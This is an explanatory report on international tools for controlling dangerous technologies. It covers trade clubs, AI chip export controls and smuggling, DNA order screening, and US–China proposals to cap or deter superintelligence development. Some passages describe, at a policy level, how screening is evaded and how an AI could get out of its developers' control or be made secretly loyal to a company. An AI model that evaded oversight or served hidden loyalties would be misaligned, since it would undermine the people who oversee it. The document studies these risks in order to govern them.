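The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to penalize countries that did not join. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's section on trade with non-parties, required members to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Later bans covered more chemicals and products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Exporting members also had a reason to persuade customer countries to join. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993 these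 members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption.

Members could exempt a non-party that followed the treaty's controls and reported its data. Taiwan could not join the treaty because most governments do not recognize it as a state, but it adopted the controls anyway to protect its trade.

The Montreal Protocol began with 46 countries and eventually became universal. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, which resembled it in several ways but had no mechanism to deter free riders. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans were only part of the reason it succeeded. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined only after the richer members had set up a fund to pay for the change. Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than industry had feared. These conditions kept the net cost of joining low, so even a modest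 penalty could exceed it.

The bans never stopped every individual. Smugglers have traded the chemicals since the 1990s, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025) was still proposing tighter licensing of shipments nearly four decades after the treaty. The ozone layer can recover despite some smuggling, because the damage depends on the total amount released.

### Blacklisted banks and nuclear exports

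The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses access to finance in much the same way. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later began to combat the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, but over 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, which include checks on who owns companies and accounts. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a "blacklist" of the worst cases.

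The FATF cannot fine anybody, but banks respond to its lists by charging listed countries more, checking their payments more slowly or ending business with them. In 2021 the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to get off it. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting on its progress, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, and Pakistan had detained and released him several times before. Pressure on Pakistan's government apparently led to his imprisonment. The blacklist has worked less well on North Korea and Iran, because sanctions had already cut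 them off from most of the world's banks and FATF had little more access to take away.

A few exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear technology after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. It now has 48 members and operates through guidelines rather than a treaty. Since 1992 the guidelines have required any customer that is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state to accept international inspection of all its nuclear material, not just what it buys. Kemp doubts that refusing to sell can stop a determined state, but the condition gives every state that wants foreign reactors a reason to stay under inspection.

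India would not accept full inspection. By 2008 its reactors were short of uranium and running well below capacity, but it valued its bombs more than the missing electricity. The United States wanted India as a partner and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt it. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons. China has also sold reactors to Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004. In both cases, a powerful member chose to sell rather than keep an important customer out. A club also has to discipline its own members, and in doing so it faces the same difficulties as a treaty among equals.

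### Europe's carbon charge

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism is close to a climate club. EU manufacturers pay for their carbon emissions. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have also owed a charge for the emissions from making those goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. They will start paying the charge for 2026 in February 2027, by buying certificates. The charge will reach its full rate in 2034, as European manufacturers lose their free emission permits. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt for most of the goods.

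Nordhaus expects charges of this type to attract few members, because they cover only the emissions in traded goods. Suppose a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel a year, sells 5 million to Europe and emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. At €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge on its exports to Europe would be €750 million. A domestic carbon price at the same level would cost its steelmakers €15 billion, though their government would keep the money. The steelmakers might prefer to send Europe their cleanest steel and change nothing else.

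The deduction gives governments a reason to collect the money before Europe does. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 creating its own carbon market. But Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and the EU promised the United States "additional flexibilities" that August as part of a trade deal. The charge puts most pressure on countries that depend on European customers and cannot bargain with Europe as equals.

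### Clubs for chips and AI

Governments have started to build clubs around AI, but so far for purposes other than preventing a catastrophe. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies almost unrestricted access to advanced American AI chips and limited sales to most other countries. Companies could get larger allocations if their data centres met security standards. Four months later, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, partly because it treated many friendly countries as second-class.

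Pax Silica is a partnership meant to build supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy that depend less on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia, according to a list in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By late June 2026 it had 24 member countries, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The EU also joined that month, when the European Commission signed the declaration on its behalf.

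Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators already see Pax Silica as a club whose members could use their control of the chip supply chain against outsiders. The members have the means to do so, since they include the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, initially had guest status, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

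Pax Silica has no safety rule. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that favours "pro-growth policies" over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The members could later require anyone who wanted their chips to report large training runs or secure dangerous models. Using a group that already controls the chip supply would save years of negotiation, but its members would first have to want such a rule, and most of them have just signed that declaration.

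### Law, trade rules and consent

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A club gets around this by regulating only what its members do. The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders, but did not order outsiders to stop making them. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it. Such provisions are now common. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) lists trade limits on non-parties that do not meet a treaty's requirements as one of the two most common kinds of provision on non-parties.

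But the court also found that the American embargo on Nicaragua broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Nearly all large economies have made similar promises through the WTO, whose members must generally treat each other's goods equally. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff seems to violate these rules and thinks it unwise to fit it into an existing exception. He would amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. But every WTO member must accept an amendment to the equal-treatment rule, so any member that expected to pay the tariff could block it. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) proposes a club with a different design and argues that existing rules allow it.

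Trade restrictions would be easier to justify for a club against catastrophic weapons than for one formed to cut carbon emissions. WTO rules include a security exception that explicitly covers nuclear materials and arms, and governments already rely on it when they restrict exports of sensitive technology. A general tariff on unrelated goods, such as shoes and wine, would be much harder to defend as a response to a country's failure to regulate its laboratories.

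Penalties on non-members can look like bullying even when they are lawful. Falkner and colleagues warn that climate clubs lack international legitimacy and raise questions of fairness between rich and poor countries. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) argues that Naím and his critics almost ignored law and norms. Naím replies that small deals can stay open to everyone and that the alternative is deadlock. Nordhaus goes further in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that just as national laws limit the choices of children and criminals, international law must accept that fully sovereign states cannot deal with critical global problems.

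Nordhaus also replies, less provocatively, that in his model every region prefers a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club. Even regions that stay out and pay the tariff are better off, because they benefit from other regions' emissions cuts. Outsiders might likewise prefer a club that controlled dangerous technology to no club. But they would have had no part in writing the rules, and could suspect the club of protecting its members' companies. The Montreal Protocol made that suspicion easier to tolerate by giving poorer countries extra time and money, and an AI club could similarly offer compliant countries cheap access to models and chips.

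### Rival clubs

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If they do, joining the club becomes more expensive. The country in the earlier example faced a net licensing cost of $2.5 billion and joined once the club had a quarter of the market. But a rival club might control the rest of the market and refuse to trade with anyone who adopts the licensing rule. If the first club has a share *s* of the market, staying out then costs the country $10 billion × *s*, and joining costs it $2.5 billion plus $10 billion × (1 − *s*). It will join only if *s* is above 62.5 per cent.

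A rival can also weaken a club by supplying what the club withholds. Threatening to withhold American models and chips is less effective if a country can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind and run it on Chinese chips. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and invited developing countries to take part. Such an organization can weaken the American club just by offering its partners a tolerable alternative, even if it does not aim to spread dangerous systems.

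The nuclear suppliers partly avoided competition from outside their club because the Soviet Union was a member from the beginning. An AI club that included both the United States and China would have few serious competitors, but if a club existed mainly to reduce dependence on China, China would be a competitor from the start.

### Reaching individuals

A club, like a treaty, can reach a lone attacker only through a government, and governments find it much easier to pass a law than to enforce one. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were still poor at applying them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

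Suppose 20 people, spread evenly across the world's population, would each attempt a catastrophic attack. A club persuades countries with 95 per cent of that population to adopt controls that stop 90 per cent of attempts. On average, about 2.9 attempts get through. If the remaining countries joined and enforced the rules equally well, the number would fall to 2. If existing members instead stopped 99 per cent of attempts, it would fall to about 1.2, provided that attackers did not move to non-member countries.

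By that stage, better enforcement matters more than wider membership, and exclusion is a poor way to improve it because losing trade will not give a government the inspectors and laboratories it lacks. The club would do better to pay for them, as members of the Montreal Protocol paid for new refrigerator factories, and to penalize only governments that could enforce the rule but choose not to.

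## Controlling scarce inputs to keep the number of parties small

Both treaties and clubs depend on governments to police the people inside their borders. Governments can sometimes make that job much smaller by controlling a *chokepoint*, an input that a dangerous activity requires and that few suppliers make. If a million people could misuse a technology, but all of them need a part that five companies make in three countries, those three governments can restrict the part without an agreement among the other 190. Enriched uranium was a chokepoint until centrifuges made it easier to produce.

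In Sotos's formula for how long civilization lasts, controlling a scarce input lowers the number of capable actors without changing anyone's motives. With 10,000 actors, each with a 0.001 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the median survival time was 7 years. If controls kept the input from 98 per cent of them, 200 would remain and the median would rise to about 350 years. The real gain would be smaller, because the actors who got round the controls would probably be the most determined.

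### Who makes and owns AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. TSMC prints its most advanced circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has never shipped one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence. Japan makes other essential equipment, so the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could together control nearly the whole supply of AI chips.

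Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The American and Chinese governments could therefore inspect more than four fifths of that compute on their own territory.

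### American export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more to hold back a rival than to prevent a catastrophe. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, over 20 in all. They also need one if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in such a country, wherever the buyer is, as guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026.

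Until recently, Chinese companies could generally avoid the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in an embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $20 million. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary considers the risk of chips being diverted through these countries higher than normal, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

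Export controls on chips would not stop a cult in an allied country from renting them, because the controls depend on where a customer is based, not on what it does with the chips. A safety agreement could adapt these controls, for example by requiring data centres to identify every large customer.

The American government has also wavered over whether to withhold the chips. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and began to judge each application separately, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge then pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China was less eager to buy. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case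 import licenses*, reports that Chinese companies had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips they were allowed to buy. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

### How many chips get through

In December 2026 Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Estimates of the scale are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations describe chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s that smugglers allegedly diverted or that went missing by the end of 2025. Two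 cases account for most of that. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators have probably missed many other shipments. Epoch AI assumes they detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. It also makes a separate estimate by multiplying the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each seems to sell. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

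Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China through Malaysia. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion in servers from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The price per server was typical of AI machines, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling, since trade records often disagree. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, finds that restricted chips also reach China through purchases by universities.

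Export controls are much better at limiting activities that need chips in bulk than those that need only a few. The smuggled chips amount to roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so China still has far less than the United States. But a group that needed 100 chips for some dangerous purpose would have to obtain only one in every 6,600 of those already smuggled.

### Screening orders for DNA

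Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert examines any close match. Most matches are innocent, because people who develop vaccines and tests need pieces of dangerous organisms. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether it has a legitimate use for the material. If the company isn't satisfied, it can refuse the order and report it.

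Several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen in this way. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes. The protection is weaker than that figure suggests, because an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them.

Screening also costs money, and Carlson found that many suppliers in the industry have sold below cost and gone bankrupt. A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, so companies that screen have good reason to want a law that requires their competitors to do the same.

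Tests have found serious gaps even among companies that do screen. In one that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. Because the orders were disguised, the result shows only how screening copes with deliberate evasion. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to still work. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

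Even good screening can fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose every company catches a dangerous order nine times in ten, independently of the others. A buyer who tries seven companies has a slightly better than even chance of getting the order filled. If the first company to refuse him warns the others and the police, he may get only one attempt. Sharing information about suspicious customers could therefore help more than a modest improvement in screening software. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system to share this information.

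US law has not kept up with the technology. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. It never covered buyers without federal money. In May 2025, before it had made much difference, Donald Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would go further by having the Commerce Department require sellers to screen orders.

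The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The duty would cover makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as companies that sell DNA. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. If all three made screening compulsory, they could also ban their laboratories from buying from foreign companies that don't screen. Many foreign suppliers would probably start screening to keep those customers.

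### What ends a chokepoint

A chokepoint can fail in five ways, and chips and DNA are vulnerable to different ones.

| What weakens the control | AI chips | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Weaker chips in larger numbers | Natural samples and laboratory collections |
| New suppliers | Very hard to establish, but China is paying for them | Much easier to establish |
| Stockpiles | Lose value as chips improve | Keep for many years |
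| Lower input needs | Falling quickly | Already tiny |
| Copies of the finished product | Open-weight models | Living organisms |

Substitutes can weaken controls on scarce inputs. A developer that lacks advanced chips can link many weaker ones together, as Huawei does, though this takes more electricity and harder engineering. In biology, the alternative to buying DNA is often to obtain the organism itself. Screening DNA orders therefore helps most against organisms that are hard to get any other way, such as newly designed ones or smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

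**New suppliers.** Controls on chips are less exposed to new suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Huawei's are so much weaker that their total computing power will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even that depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Epoch AI also thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced chip-printing machines before 2030.

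These estimates suggest that the chip chokepoint will last several more years, but the controls give China a reason to end it. A government that fears losing its supply will pay for domestic factories that make no commercial sense. The DNA synthesis market is much easier to enter, and large suppliers already operate in the United States, Europe and China. But no government is known to want terrorists to have easy access to synthetic DNA, so nobody has a comparable reason to spend billions on defeating the screening. The United States and China could both require screening without giving up a strategic advantage.

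**Stockpiles.** All the chips smuggled into China through 2025 provide about 3 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will produce in 2026. A stockpile of chips therefore soon becomes small compared with what others have, though it can still do everything it could when new. Frozen DNA lasts for decades and takes up almost no room. New screening laws would not affect material that laboratories have already bought.

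**Lower input needs.** Even if algorithmic progress only halved the number of chips needed each year, a training project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Running a model takes fewer still. Stewart cites an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million AI agents at once using the best models, or nearly two billion using cheaper ones. Someone running a few hundred agents for a harmful purpose would use too little of that capacity for anyone to notice from the quantity alone.

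A laboratory already needs very little DNA, so no similar decline is ahead. A tube that fits in an envelope can be enough, and customs officers have almost no chance of finding it. Chip smugglers have to move thousands of heavy servers, which then need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can look for a large data centre even if they missed the shipments. With DNA, the company that receives the order may be the only one with a chance to stop it.

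An organism multiplies and a trained model is a set of files, so both can be copied once they exist. Chip controls can delay a developer that has to train its own model, but they can't delay people who download an existing one. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 can run on far less computing power than the limit in the November rule. The rule also removed an export category for AI model weights, left over from the Biden chip rule that the Trump administration had abandoned. That category had never covered open-weight models.

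## AI agreements between a few powers, and how long they would hold

The United States and China host most of the world's AI computing power, so for now they could stop most large-scale training just by restricting it at home. Drafts of a treaty to limit training go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Three later proposals describe in more detail how the two leading powers would deal with each other and everyone else.

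MIRI wants a halt, known as Plan S. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a slowdown, which it calls Plan A. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect the powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

| | Plan S | Plan A | Threats of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parties | United States and China | United States and China | No treaty needed |
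| What it limits | Training compute and research | AI capability, under a ceiling that rises | Any project that a rival finds too threatening |
| How rivals check | Tracking chips, inspections | Tracking chips, audits, published research | Spying, and perhaps inspections |
| Everyone else | Joins, or faces sanctions and possibly force | Follows the rules in return for benefits | Terrorists and rogue states cannot get chips or dangerous models |

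### Plan S: a halt with a low cap

Plan S would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that decides unanimously and at first includes only the United States and China. Other countries would join the agreement, and powerful ones might get council seats, but Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly.

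The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

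Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored sites. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and informants. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run. A member would have five days to answer an inquiry about a possible breach.

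Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. So the two powers would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, refuse to sell chips to those that stayed out, and impose sanctions where necessary. As a last resort, members could attack a site where somebody was building superintelligence, though the agreement alone cannot make such an attack lawful against a state that never signed.

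A member would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. But if the council must rule unanimously, the United States and China could presumably each block a ruling against itself, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing between those two.

### Plan A: a slowdown with a rising ceiling

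The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Then they locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies keep training better models below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers spend the following years using systems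 at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A allows this much progress because *Introducing Plan A* expects the deal to break down eventually. The paper cites the fate of New START as a warning and gives two technical reasons for hurry. A government that hid 1.5 per cent of the chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat over a decade, and better chips and methods might eventually let a machine of the size a university could own do the same.

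In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it was doing so. There would be no global regulator. The deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. In return for following the rules, other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* calls this generous but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Other countries will be limited in this way only while advanced AI stays expensive.

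### Sabotage instead of signatures

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities it would forbid. They expect deterrence to work without a treaty. If one power seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would try to disable the project. They could start with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because each power would expect this response, none would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

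Terrorists are harder to deter, so the strategy relies on keeping the means away from them. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, perhaps with chips that report their location and shut down if moved to the wrong country. Companies would protect their models well enough to stop a rich terrorist group, though probably not a superpower. States would agree to ban open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

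Under this kind of deterrence, a single rival willing to attack is enough to stop a project, so having more rivals makes a dangerous project less likely to succeed. It also makes a mistaken attack more likely, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of nine rivals independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance that at least one would attack it would be 37 per cent.

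Falling costs make sabotage harder, because a rival can sabotage only what it can find. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre but not a few racks of chips in an office building. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will give way to a slow, jointly supervised project to develop superintelligence.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

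Even if everyone obeys a cap on training compute, better methods gradually weaken it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *C* operations to train today, and algorithmic progress reduces that number by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ operations. A cap at *K* stops working once this falls to *K*, so the cap lasts

*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(*g*) years.

The estimates of *g* discussed earlier mostly run from about 2 to 60.

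| How far the cap is below today's requirement (*C*/*K*) | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 21 months |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the Plan S cap. If the compute needed to match Grok-3 falls tenfold a year from its release, a developer could match it with a legal training run in February 2027. If it falls threefold a year, a developer could do so in spring 2029.

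Each tenfold cut in the cap adds only 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, and one year if it is tenfold. A cap alone therefore cannot provide the decades that Plan S might need. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations today. To last 30 years at threefold progress, a cap would have to be about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which one H100 can perform in roughly a tenth of a second.

Nobody knows *C*, which is one reason Scher and colleagues set the cap so low. The cap may last longer than the table suggests if the best new methods help less at small scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But it fails immediately if somebody has already trained a dangerous model and released its weights.

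Regulators face a related problem if they use a fixed compute threshold to decide which models to inspect, because developers' growing budgets push more models over it every year, even if methods stay the same. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### Lowering the cap or limiting research

One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. With threefold progress a year, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year, and so would the number of chips that anyone could own without inspection. The Plan S limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After four years it would be a fifth of one H100, roughly the power of a good home computer. With tenfold progress a year, the limit would reach that level in about two years.

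The inspectors would then have to visit many more owners. A cluster of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, so at first the inspectors would deal mostly with companies and large institutions. Suppose 500 owners exceed the limit today, and the number triples each time the limit falls by two thirds. After four such reductions in four years, there would be 40,500. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

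They would instead reduce *g* by limiting research. If *g* fell from 3 to 1.5, a cap 100 times below the requirement would last 11 years instead of four. The ban would cover research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training across scattered machines. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

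A research ban also protects against sudden drops in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the Transformer, cut that compute by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention today would reduce the time a cap holds from 4.2 years to 2.4 years, perhaps without warning.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, far fewer than the number with computers but many more than the number of companies that can afford frontier training. Governments would have to interview researchers, protect informants and gather intelligence on their work. Since a new method can begin as an idea in a notebook, a country with no large data centre could still matter to the agreement. Either remedy would extend an agreement about a few hundred buildings in two countries to cover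 people all over the world.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and no company could secretly make its models loyal to itself. To slow the spread of cheaper methods, the governments would try to get most improvements from extra computing power.

In an online discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one critic objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic proposed restricting such knowledge to researchers with security clearance and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could secretly use it. Secrecy keeps the method from third parties, but the two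 governments still have to trust each other not to use it, and using it would take much less hardware.

### Can rivals check each other?

Verification is easiest while AI needs a lot of hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, either by controlling where chips go or changing how they work. Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Training usually requires many chips to exchange data very quickly, so Plan S would let inspectors limit the connections between them. The chips could still answer users' questions, but large training runs would be much harder.

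The cost of monitoring seems manageable. Kokotajlo's group expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The equipment does not exist yet, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that developing it would take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds several workable approaches but expects severe political difficulties in regulating AI inside weapons and other mobile devices.

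Some chips would stay hidden despite an agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) if it started a year before the deal. A share that small matters little in a race against much larger projects run openly. It matters more under a complete halt, because those projects would have stopped, and it matters more each year as training gets cheaper.

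Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can expose targets. This may matter less for AI than for missiles, because the largest data centres are already visible by satellite. But those data centres also hold company and military secrets that inspections could reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though both governments would first have to trust that system.

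Two powers can have the same good evidence and still disagree about what it means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes how each side would see the other's computing but not how they would settle disputes. A missile launch is unmistakable, but experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. The essay argues that deterrence works much less well when the alarm depends on a panel of experts. Plan S has a procedure for disputes, but it depends on the two governments agreeing.

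In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with the American government suddenly commanding its industry as China's does and the Chinese government becoming as open to audit as American institutions. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution that combines technical skill, legal authority and access to the top leaders. The officials who understand the models often cannot make decisions about them.

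### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had proposed a joint cap on training. The United States would lose its lead under a cap, as Scher and colleagues admit, and the American *2025 AI Action Plan* starts from the position that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that has attacked other countries' efforts to coordinate AI rules but has kept some work on cybersecurity and on making AI systems do what people intend.

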